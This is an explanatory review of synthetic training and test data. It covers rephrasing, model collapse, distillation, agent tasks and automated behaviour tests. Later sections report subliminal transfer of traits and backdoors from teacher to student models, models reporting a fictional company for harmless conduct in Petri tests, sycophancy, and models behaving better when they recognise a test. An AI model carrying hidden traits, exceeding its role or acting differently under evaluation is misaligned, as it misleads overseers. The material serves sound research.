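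Other studies found different thresholds. DatologyAI saw a clear gain when the rewriter grew from 1 billion to 3 billion weights, and a small one from 3 billion to 8 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion weights was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the 8 billion one and sometimes worse. The threshold probably depends on the prompt and the model family. None of the three studies gives a developer much reason to pay for a very large rewriter.

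A generator that follows its prompt more closely can also produce worse training data. Niklaus and colleagues read 1,000 math problems from each of two models of the same size. Every output from Qwen 3 contained a problem and a solution, as the prompt required, while only 68 percent of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Qwen 3 had started 115 of its outputs with identical wording, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The researchers attribute the result to "template collapse", in which a generator's texts are so consistent that a model soon learns little more from them. A judge that grades outputs one at a time would miss this repetition and prefer Qwen 3.

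FinePhrase is a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, built with SmolLM2 in the math, table, FAQ and tutorial formats. It took about 14,700 hours of processor time. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 hours with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### The BeyondWeb results

The largest claimed gain comes from BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own rephrasing method, which mixes many formats and styles. A model with 8 billion weights needed 23 billion tokens of a BeyondWeb mixture to match its performance with 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a speed-up of 7.7 times. The speed-up was 2.7 times when compared with Nemotron-CC's generated text.

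DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that good synthetic data is valuable and hard to make. The larger figure also reflects page selection as well as rewriting, because the company rewrote pages it had selected for quality and compared the result with RedPajama, a web dataset chosen for its minimal curation. The comparison with Nemotron-CC is fairer, since those rewrites also came from high-quality pages. At the end of training, BeyondWeb led Nemotron-CC by 2.6 percentage points, 63.7 to 61.1.

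One of the company's smaller experiments started with 10 billion tokens of real text. Training on all of it twice gave an average score of 45.5 percent. Replacing the second pass with a model's continuations of the passages gave 46.2 percent, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of real text. The model that wrote the continuations had itself been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added facts from its own training.

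### Getting more from the same pages

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied pretraining with plenty of computing power but only 200 million tokens of real text. With 32 rewrites of each page, a model with 300 million weights performed as though it had been trained on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the rewrites of a page, followed by the page itself, into one long "megadoc" raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting the page into pieces and inserting generated reasoning that leads from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80.

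These figures aren't comparable with the 5 to 10 times speedup from Kang and colleagues, who measured training speed and had no shortage of web text. Kim and colleagues also tested their models on the same kind of web text as the original pages, so the improvement can't be explained by a closer match to a benchmark's style.

Putting the real page last worked slightly better than putting it first. A rewrite usually has less detail than its source, and the researchers suspect that a model learns more from predicting the full page from the rewrite than from predicting the rewrite from the page. They relate this to epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure proposed by Finzi and colleagues. Much of the benefit of megadocs at high numbers of rewrites came from longer training, since the models could take five times as many steps before they began to overfit, which means memorizing their training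 data and doing worse on new text.

The generator in these experiments was much stronger than the model it helped to train, so it may have passed on its own knowledge. Roberts and colleagues largely ruled this out in a separate experiment. They made each rewriter the same size as the final model, trained it on the same 5 billion tokens, and taught it to follow instructions with only 1,000 rewrites from a stronger model. At every size up to 3 billion weights, adding the rewriter's text still beat the best result from the original text alone. This fits the argument that computation can make existing information easier to learn without adding new information.

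A rewriter can also add false statements. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used a model with about 1 billion weights to turn web pages into new formats such as questions and answers. A judge rated only 34.8 percent of the results faithful to the page. After the researchers trained the generator with that judge's verdicts as part of its reward, the figure rose to 96.1 percent. The judge agreed with reference labels from a larger model 95 percent of the time, but a generator can learn to produce text that passes a particular judge without being faithful, so an independent check matters. On one such check, the share of outputs whose names of people, places and organizations mostly matched the source rose much less, from 62 to 76 percent.

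Rewarding faithfulness made the generated text more useful for training. With 800 million tokens of real text, the full method was equivalent to 5.2 times as much unique text as simple repetition, but only 2.1 times as much without the faithfulness reward.

### Model collapse

If each new model trains on the previous model's output, small errors can build up over generations. Researchers call this model collapse, and a bell curve is enough to illustrate it.

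Draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and fit a new normal distribution to them. Draw 100 samples from that one, fit again, and so on. Each fitted curve takes its center from its own samples, so they lie slightly closer to it than to the true center. As a result, the standard fit underestimates the variance by an average of 1 part in 100. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is

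(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37.

A typical run ends with a variance of about 0.13, below the average, because a few runs that keep much more of their variance pull the average up. Rare values disappear first. At the start, about 1 sample in 370 lies at least three standard deviations from the center. With a variance of 0.37 and the same center, only about 1 in 1.4 million falls that far out, although the middle of the curve still looks fine. In language, the rare values might be unusual words or obscure facts.

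*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues showed this pattern in 2024 in two small generative models and in the language model OPT. They distinguished early collapse, when rare cases vanish, from late collapse, when the outputs form what *Context Collapse* (2026) calls "a narrow, low-variance distribution."

The calculation changes completely if nobody throws the old data away. Keep the original 100 samples and every later batch, and fit each new curve to all of them. In round t there are 100t samples, and the expected variance shrinks by only 1 part in 100t². Over any number of rounds, the total loss is at most

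(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/600,

or 1.6 percent. The sum in brackets is π²/6, the constant in the title of Dey and Donoho's *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), which analyzes this way of reusing data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had reached the same conclusion for linear regression. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the error stays below a fixed limit, even though real data makes up an ever smaller share. Discarding the old data but generating more each time only slows the error's growth.

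The argument continues, partly because people use "collapse" to mean different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit. Others mean any lasting disadvantage compared with clean data, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed share of human data each round does not seem to be enough, and leaves open how much is needed.

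Kang and colleagues pretrained models on mixtures of web and generated text. Their fitted curves give every mixture a lower value of E than web text alone, which contradicts the prediction that any synthetic data must eventually hold a model back. Rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they examined. Generated textbooks did raise the loss on many kinds of text, especially with small data budgets, much as the theory of collapse predicts. They tested only one round, so their results don't show whether errors build up over repeated rounds, and their largest model had only 3 billion weights.

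Rephrasing retains some of the rare words and facts in human writing, since every rewrite starts from a page that somebody wrote. How well this works depends on how closely the rewriter follows the page. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 pages and their rewrites into eight groups by meaning. With their trained generator, 99.2 percent of the rewrites were in the same group as their source, compared with 42.2 percent with the untrained one. Even the trained generator's rewrites were somewhat more predictable than the originals.

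The original pages are also becoming a less reliable source of human text, because models now write some of the web. Roberts and colleagues therefore used only pages archived before 2023. A developer who needs trillions of recent tokens can't do that, and may be training on an earlier model's output without knowing it.

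## Generated examples for later training

Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of examples, or at most a few million, which is few enough for a developer to check each one, unlike the trillions of tokens in pretraining text. The model learns to imitate the response in each example. This can be a short answer, a worked solution, one side of a dialogue, or the actions of an agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. A generator can write the requests, the responses or both.

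### Expanding a small seed set

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that people had written. Their program grew this seed set in a loop:

1. It put eight tasks from the pool into a prompt, most of them human-written.
2. GPT-3, then a leading model, continued the list with new instructions.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction, such as a paragraph to summarize and its summary.
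4. The program dropped instructions whose wording was too close to one already in the pool, and added the rest.

The loop produced about 52,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own examples. In a sample of 200, 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct. The filter in step 4 keeps the tasks varied but can't detect wrong answers. Still, the fine-tuned model followed unfamiliar instructions far better than before. It probably learned mainly to respond to an instruction with an answer, which it can learn even from examples with wrong answers.

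To generate a dialogue, such as one with the refund assistant, developers usually have one model play the customer and another, with the policy in its prompt, play the agent.

Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed recipe with Autodata, an agent that acts as a data scientist. According to a summary by arxiviq, a model with 4 billion weights scored 0.441 on legal reasoning after reinforcement learning on the agent's examples, compared with 0.377 for examples from a fixed Self-Instruct recipe. A model about a hundred times larger, without this training, scored 0.404. The improvement over the fixed recipe was smaller on computer science research tasks, from 0.727 to 0.774. The agent uses more computation than the fixed recipe to write the examples.

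### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the responses of a stronger model, the teacher. The developer collects requests, has the teacher answer them, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If the teacher is a reasoning model, its answers include its written reasoning, which the student also learns to imitate.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. The fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 math competition. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0 percent. Newer models have passed both scores, but the comparison explains why the method is popular, because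 it shows that a small model can copy a way of reasoning that it would have trouble finding for itself.

Anyone who can send a model questions can collect its answers, with or without the owner's permission. The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar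 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each request, a check scores them, and the developer trains only on those that pass. The generator can be a teacher or the student itself. Song and colleagues write the training step as a search for the model f that maximizes the average of

log f(y | x) × 1[û(x, y) ≥ τ].

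Here x is a request, y is an answer sampled from the current model, û is the check's score and τ is the pass mark. The last factor is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, so the model trains only on answers that pass and gets no examples marked as mistakes to avoid.

The method also tilts the training set toward easy questions. Suppose the model writes ten answers to each question. A question it gets right 90 percent of the time contributes about nine examples, and one it gets right 10 percent of the time contributes about one. A question it gets right 1 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of contributing none. Developers can limit the number of examples per question, but that doesn't add examples for questions the model never answers correctly.

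The choice of check depends on the task. For programming, the developer can run the code. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes two ways to produce large numbers of programming tasks. SWE-smith puts bugs into working code, and R2E-Gym derives tasks from recorded changes to real projects. Unit tests then check the solutions with little compute and without a model judging them, though wrong programs sometimes pass.

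Developers can often check a generated math solution against a known answer. The same approach works for some agent tasks. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trains agents that operate websites. When its pipeline creates a task that only involves looking something up, it also works out the correct answer or a database query that returns it. This check covers only the final answer, not the steps before it, so a solution with two errors that cancel out will pass and the student will learn from the faulty reasoning.

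A judge can assess answers to requests that have neither tests nor a known answer. For example, it can check whether a reply to an angry customer is polite and applies the refund policy correctly. On hard requests, though, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong, and those wrong answers would all go into the training set.

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) combines several checks. Different agents attempt each generated task to show whether it is possible and how hard it is. A generated program checks the outcome, a judge model reads the record of the attempt, and an agent judge looks for cases in which the program needs fixing. The agent judge is expensive, so the researchers use it only while building the tasks. That makes sense because a fault in the program can affect the checking of every later attempt.

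### Tasks for agents

Training an agent requires examples of whole trajectories, which are sequences of messages, tool calls and results. *Agent Seer* (2026) groups the methods for generating them by how they handle tool calls. Some pipelines call the real tool, including TOUCAN, which has produced 1.5 million trajectories. Others simulate the tool, and a few work only from its written specification.

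The last approach suits companies that can't let a data generator use their live systems. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) checks each generated call against the specification without running it. This can catch a missing field, or text where a number should be, but not a correctly formatted refund to the wrong customer.

When a task changes something, the check has to inspect the result. For each generated task, *SCALECUA* (2026) also generates a short Python program that examines the files or settings the agent leaves behind. About 94.5 percent of these programs ran, at a cost of about one dollar per accepted task, but a program can run and still check the wrong thing. Removing the judge model that reviews the programs lowered the share that ran by 32.2 percent.

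The simulated world can also be broken. If the checkout button in a generated shop does nothing, even a perfect agent fails, and reinforcement learning penalizes it for the website's bug. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that such bugs caused a large share of failures on unchecked generated websites. Rewarding partial progress didn't solve the problem and sometimes added new errors. On verified websites, most of the remaining failures were the agent's own, with more of them in banking, healthcare and government tasks, which have longer procedures.

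*Fara-1.5* concludes that the variety of environments matters more than the amount of data, and that more trajectories from the same environments can't substitute for variety. *CUA-Gym* reports that performance on programming tasks kept rising with the number of tasks, with no sign of leveling off at tens of thousands. These findings may be compatible, because one of the programming projects drew on thousands of codebases, so more tasks also meant more variety.

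#### Repairing examples instead of discarding them

*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to call software functions. To generate each example, the pipeline first chooses the functions that the correct answer will use from a pool of 5,281. A model then writes a request that requires exactly those functions, followed by the calls themselves, with every argument filled in. If the target is two calls to a weather function, the request might ask about the weather in Paris and Rome. Because the functions are chosen first, the checks can compare the request with a known target.

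After each step, fixed rules check the format and a judge model, Qwen-Max, checks the meaning. If either check fails, the generator gets the failed version back with a description of the problem and tries again, up to three times. Writing the request was the hardest step, with 18 percent of the examples needing at least one retry. A request can read naturally but leave out a date that the function needs.

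Zeng and colleagues compared this with simpler uses of the same generator, on a benchmark of function calling:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 82.14% |
| Generated examples without feedback | 79.97% |
| Generated examples, failures discarded | 82.56% |
| Generated examples, failures repaired | 86.40% |

Training on unchecked examples made the model worse, and filtering them did little more than undo the damage. Repairing the examples worked much better, partly because it keeps difficult ones that a filter discards. But a filter also leaves fewer examples, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from difficulty and how much from quantity. The pool included the benchmark's own functions, but removing them lowered the score by only a third of a point, so the model hadn't simply memorized them.

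On a second benchmark, the overall score rose from 64.9 to 72.1 percent, but the score for choices that depend on a user's profile fell from 64 to 60 percent. Training on two other generated datasets lowered it to 54 percent. Their examples taught the models to call functions correctly, but may also have made them less likely to take the user into account.

Qwen-Max agreed with human reviewers on 94 of 100 examples. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 88 to 97 percent. The pipeline also never ran the calls, so the student's training data contained no timeouts or error messages, which a working agent routinely has to handle.

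ToolLoop doesn't use the student's weaknesses to choose what to teach. *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026), from the workplace software company ServiceNow, presents a different approach. According to an AI-written summary, SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), the system turns an agent's failures and a stronger teacher's successes into new, verified tasks in the same software environment. As the agent improves, its failures change, and so do the tasks. The summary gives no results, but the idea addresses rejection sampling's bias toward easy questions if the teacher can solve what the agent can't.

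### The last tenth of the human data

Even when generated examples are cheap and a pipeline can check them, paying people for a few may be worthwhile. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human training examples with examples from GPT-3.5, keeping the size of the training set fixed. They used eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about one. Replacing the first 90 percent of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10 percent often did more. In training sets of 5,000, including 125 human examples gave reliably better results than using none.

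They also estimated how many generated examples it would take to match 200 additional human ones. Performance y rose with the number of generated examples x roughly as

y = a₀ + a₁ log x.

On such a curve, each doubling of the data improves performance by the same amount. If a doubling adds one point and the 200 human examples add four, matching them takes four doublings, or 16 times as much generated data. The estimate was more than 17,000 additional examples on one dataset and about 200,000 on another. Ashok and May advise against taking these figures literally, because a small error in measuring performance causes a large error in the estimated number of examples.

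The generated questions were longer than the human ones, and the generated examples copied more wording from the source text. People tended to ask about the beginning of a text, while the generator drew on all of it. The test questions came from the same human-made datasets, so the human training examples may have helped the student partly because they reflected the habits of the people who wrote the test. Some of those habits, such as asking about the first paragraph, have no value outside the test, but others reflect how people normally ask questions, which an assistant for the public needs to handle.

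A current generator might need fewer human examples than GPT-3.5 did. The shop with a few dozen real conversations should still add some of them to the five thousand generated dialogues in its training set and keep the rest for testing, which is easy to do.

### Repeated self-training

A model that improves by training on its own filtered answers can generate new answers, filter those and train again. But once it mostly writes answers that its own judge approves, filtering has little left to remove. Song and colleagues tested repeated rounds on grade-school math with four Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Within two or three rounds, filtering hardly improved the answers anymore, and the larger models reached this point no later than the smaller ones. When the judge judged answers without written reasoning, the gain was almost gone after one round.

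The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k.

Self-training can raise a model's accuracy on single answers while lowering its pass@100, the share of questions it gets right at least once in 100 attempts. For example, a model might at first answer one question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 5 percent of the time. After self-training, those rates become 90 percent and 0.1 percent. Average single-answer accuracy rises from 32.5 to 45 percent. But the chance of getting the second question right at least once in 100 attempts drops from almost certain to less than 10 percent, so pass@100 falls from nearly 100 percent to about 55 percent.

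Song and colleagues suspect that the judge fails to recognize correct answers when they are rare, so training settles on wrong ones. Model collapse also removes rare cases first, but here the filter may help remove them. Accuracy on single answers, which developers usually report, would show only the improvement.

### Subliminal learning

All the checks so far cover only what an example contains. Cloud and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) showed that a student can pick up traits from its teacher that the examples don't mention. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "845, 778, 982." A program removed every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favorite animal,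 this student named the teacher's far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its students gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of open-ended questions, even though the filter had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later work transferred backdoors (hidden triggers for a behavior) in the same way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also acquire a trait related to the teacher's. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss the change.

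The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). One possible explanation is that an instruction to love cats changes the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work by Blank and colleagues showing that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed set of values, called a steering vector, to that activity. A student with the same internal structure may learn to reproduce the numbers by learning a similar vector, which would also make it love cats.

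Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a layer's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Matrix B has only r columns and matrix A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a layer of 4,000 by 4,000 weights and a rank r of 8, LoRA trains 64,000 parameters instead of 16 million. With so few parameters, the student may not be able to learn the teacher's choice of digits without also learning the trait.

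Nief and colleagues varied the rank for a teacher whose answers favored wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on the teacher's numbers, the figure was 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32, and 10 percent at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

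These results make accidental transfer less likely, but they are only partly reassuring. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether that service uses LoRA. Companies also have good reason to use the same system prompt in training and in the product. The effect is strongest when the prompts match, and with one such prompt the wolf figure reached 98 percent.

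Using a model only to select examples does not avoid the problem either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that passes on a trait by scoring existing data that the biased teacher did not write and keeping the examples that agree with the teacher.

A teacher from a different model family reduces the risk. Nief and colleagues also cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* looks for acquired traits in the student's LoRA correction, without needing the training data. A developer who can do none of these can still test the student's behavior broadly, including on subjects unrelated to its training examples.

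## Generated tests

Testing a model broadly takes more material than most teams can write by hand, so they have models write that too. A test has up to four parts: the question or task for the tested model; the scenario around it, such as a shop's policy, its order records and the tools the assistant can use; someone to play the user, if the test is a conversation; and an answer key.

A model can write any of these parts, and people or ordinary programs can do the rest. The choice matters most for the key, because a wrong key marks correct answers as mistakes, while a dull question only wastes one place in the test. The shop could have a model write stories about 500 customers from a list of purchase dates and products, and have a short program use the same list to work out who is owed a refund. The key will then be right even if the model wrongly counts the 30 days from delivery.

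### Statements with a built-in key

An early large example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). For many of the tests, the researchers asked a language model to write statements that someone with a particular trait, such as a desire for power, would agree with, and others that this person would reject. They then asked the tested model whether it agreed with each statement. Because the prompt specified the trait and whether the person would agree, every statement came labeled with the answer that matched the trait.

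After filtering out weak examples with another model, the team had 154 datasets, and human raters agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. The team found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to them, a behavior called sycophancy.

Tests like these record only what a model writes in a single reply. A model may say it has no interest in power but behave differently when it has tools and twenty turns to use them.

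### Simulated users

In longer tests, the AI agent being tested needs someone to talk to. One widely used benchmark, τ³-bench, has 375 customer-service tasks for airlines, banks, shops and phone companies. A model plays the customer and follows private instructions, such as to rebook a flight, or cancel the ticket if that is impossible. The agent sees only the customer's messages, the company's policy and its tools, such as a function that lists purchased tickets. For many tasks, a program can then compare the company's records with what they should contain.

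This check assumes that the simulated customer follows its instructions. If it cancels the ticket without first asking to rebook, the records will be wrong and the agent will fail the task, even though the agent did what the customer asked. Simulated customers can also be too agreeable, like the model in Kapania and colleagues' study that congratulated another for refusing to stereotype.

### Automated behavior tests

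In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that automates nearly the whole test. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation and a behavior of interest. An auditor model then plans the test, writes a system prompt for the model under test (the target), plays the users and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. For example, if the target opens a mailbox, the auditor writes the emails. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other qualities, so the researcher can read the most worrying transcripts first.

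Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In some tests, the model being tested worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. That would also be a problem for generated scenarios, because a model writing one about secret documents would probably draw on the same plots.

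Anthropic called these results "very provisional", and its announcement gave no figure for how often the judge agreed with people.

Petri explores many behaviors, whereas the tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe measures how often a single known behavior occurs. It works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what to look for.
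2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios that might bring out the behavior, each with a setting, a user and a system prompt for the target.
3. **Rollout.** An agent acts out each scenario with the target, playing both the user and the tools.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another model summarizes the whole set.

One behavior studied was encouraging a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher.

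To check the judge, the researchers labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the rankings. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.9, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes these two models made. A judge could also rank transcripts correctly but score them all two points too high, which would inflate the elicitation rate. But Opus 4.1 and the human labelers agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, which matters more for a cutoff at 7.

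In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested the whole pipeline. They used system prompts to give copies of a model ten different quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, and hid those prompts from the judge. Bloom clearly distinguished the altered copy from the original for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found by reading the transcripts that the original model promoted itself just as much.

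### Tests that the generator couldn't pass

Bloom is less suitable for checking whether a difficult math solution is correct, because the judge may be unable to tell. Using a model to write hard questions raises the same problem. If the generator produces the answer key by solving its own questions, the key is reliable only for questions it can solve, which suggests that it can't write a test harder than it can solve. If it solves 60 percent of the hard problems it writes, 40 percent of the key will be wrong, and a stronger model will lose points for correct answers.

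Behavior tests mostly avoid this objection, because a model can write a flattering customer without being good at resisting flattery. For questions with correct answers, developers can use reverse construction, in which the generator starts with the answer and builds the question around it. It can plant a bug in working code and ask where the bug is, or insert one sentence into a 200-page manual and ask for the fact it contains. The generator might not have been able to find either one itself, but it already has the answer. Writing a problem this way can be much easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product takes vastly longer by the usual methods.

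The training pipelines that put bugs into working code, or chose the correct function calls before writing the request, used the same idea. The results still need checking because a planted bug may change nothing. The developer should confirm that the program passed its unit tests before the change and fails them afterward. The original code may also contain a bug that nobody planted, and a model that reports only that bug would be marked wrong even though the bug is real.

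The method also limits what a test can measure. Finding a sentence planted in a manual requires searching but may require very little reasoning. It is also hard to see how one would plant a sound legal strategy in a case file and then ask a model for it.

### Generating data to test judges

Developers who rely on a judge need to test it too, which usually means paying people to grade conversations. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) instead uses reverse construction, which means deciding how good a conversation should be before generating it.

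Their pipeline takes a task from τ³-bench and a criterion, such as friendliness, and picks two of three quality levels: bad, ok and good. A model writes an instruction for each chosen level. For friendliness, the bad version might tell the agent to be cold and brief, and the good version to be warm and comforting. The agent then handles the task with a simulated customer once under each instruction. Two filter judges compare the conversations, and the pair stays in the dataset only if both judges prefer the one meant to be better. The pipeline retries a rejected pair up to twice.

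A judge f under test scores each conversation separately for a criterion c. Its accuracy is the share of pairs for which

f(x⁺; c) > f(x⁻; c),

where x⁺ is the conversation meant to be better. A tie counts as a mistake, since a judge that can't tell the two apart is no help in comparing versions of an agent.

The pipeline produced 1,000 pairs for $23.63. Six people also compared the conversations in 150 pairs from the first round of generation, with three people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the intended order in 73 percent of the 150 pairs, and in 85 percent of the 104 that passed the filters. Nearly all of this increase came from the first filter. People agreed with the intended order in only 39 percent of the pairs it rejected, which means that many of the instructions had not had their intended effect. The second filter rejected ten more pairs, but people agreed with the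 intended order in eight of them.

Chang and colleagues then tested 25 models as judges. Accuracy ranged from 37 to 85 percent, and the lowest-scoring judges often gave both conversations the same score. On average, the judges got 80 percent of the friendliness pairs right but only 62 percent of the clarity pairs. Clarity may be harder to judge, or an instruction to be unclear may be harder to carry out convincingly.

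Filtering introduces a bias that the human comparison can't reveal. The filters remove some pairs whose intended order was right but which the filter judges got wrong. A new judge prone to the same errors will therefore be tested on fewer of the pairs it would get wrong, and its accuracy will look better than it is.

### Wrong answer keys

If 5 percent of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent. More generally, suppose a model is right with probability a, the key is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. If m is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key, the expected score is

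a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em.

When wrong answers never match wrong keys, m is zero and every score shrinks by the same proportion. With 5 percent wrong keys, models that are right 90 and 80 percent of the time score 85.5 and 76 percent, so their scores are too low but their order is still correct.

Wrong answer keys can change the ranking of models if one of them makes the same mistakes as the generator. On a test of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong keys, a model closely related to the generator that gives those same 50 wrong answers and gets everything else right would score 100 percent, while a perfect model would score 95 percent. When several strong models from different developers agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should check the key first.

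The shop's employee could check 50 answer keys by hand. Even if all 50 are right, as many as 6 percent of the keys in the full test could plausibly be wrong, which is enough to hide the difference between two very good assistants.

PADMÉ's results run into the same ceiling. If people agree with about 85 percent of its labels, a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85 percent. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 85.1. The dataset can show that a judge scoring 37 percent is useless, but it can't show how much better than Opus 5 a judge could be. (The ceiling is also uncertain, because the people compared only first attempts, and 230 of the 1,000 pairs came from retries.)

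### Does the generator's family have an advantage?

Even if the answer key is perfect, the questions may favor models related to the generator. Generated questions tend to reflect the generator's own knowledge and usual wording, which related models probably share. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) looked for this bias by using the same models to write test data and take the tests. Smaller models had an advantage on their own data, but larger ones did not. The researchers recommend combining data from several large models.

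Whether generated and human-written tests rank models alike depends on the task. The same study found that generated data predicted performance well for recognizing what a user wants, but less well for picking out names in a text. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025) generated questions from source documents to imitate seven subjects of the MMLU exam, and the generated questions ranked models in the same order as the originals. This is encouraging for tests of knowledge, where the document constrains both the question and the answer.

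Behavior tests give the generator more freedom, and its influence is easier to see. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions that leaned toward the Democrats than any other model. The model that acts out the scenario also matters. With most models in that role, the copy that grew steadily more cheerful scored about 6 points higher than the original on Bloom's 10-point scale. With GPT-5, the difference was only 1 point, so a researcher who used it might have missed the quirk.

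Bloom was less consistent in ranking four Claude models by their tendency to favor themselves when choosing between options. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order every time, was 0.66 when the number of examples varied and 0.63 when the length of the conversation varied, but only 0.38 when the amount of reasoning by the evaluating model varied. With four models, a value that low could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setup, so that result seems solid, but the order of the other three depended on the settings.

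In the main comparison of 16 models from several developers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, acted them out and judged the results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a better arrangement, with auditor models from two developers and judge models from three. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the absolute scores, because they depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out a given behavior, which is largely arbitrary.

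### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Generated scenarios can contain many clues, such as a customer who behaves implausibly, a tool whose results contradict each other, or an unguarded password in the first file the model opens. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, the test makes it look safer than it is.

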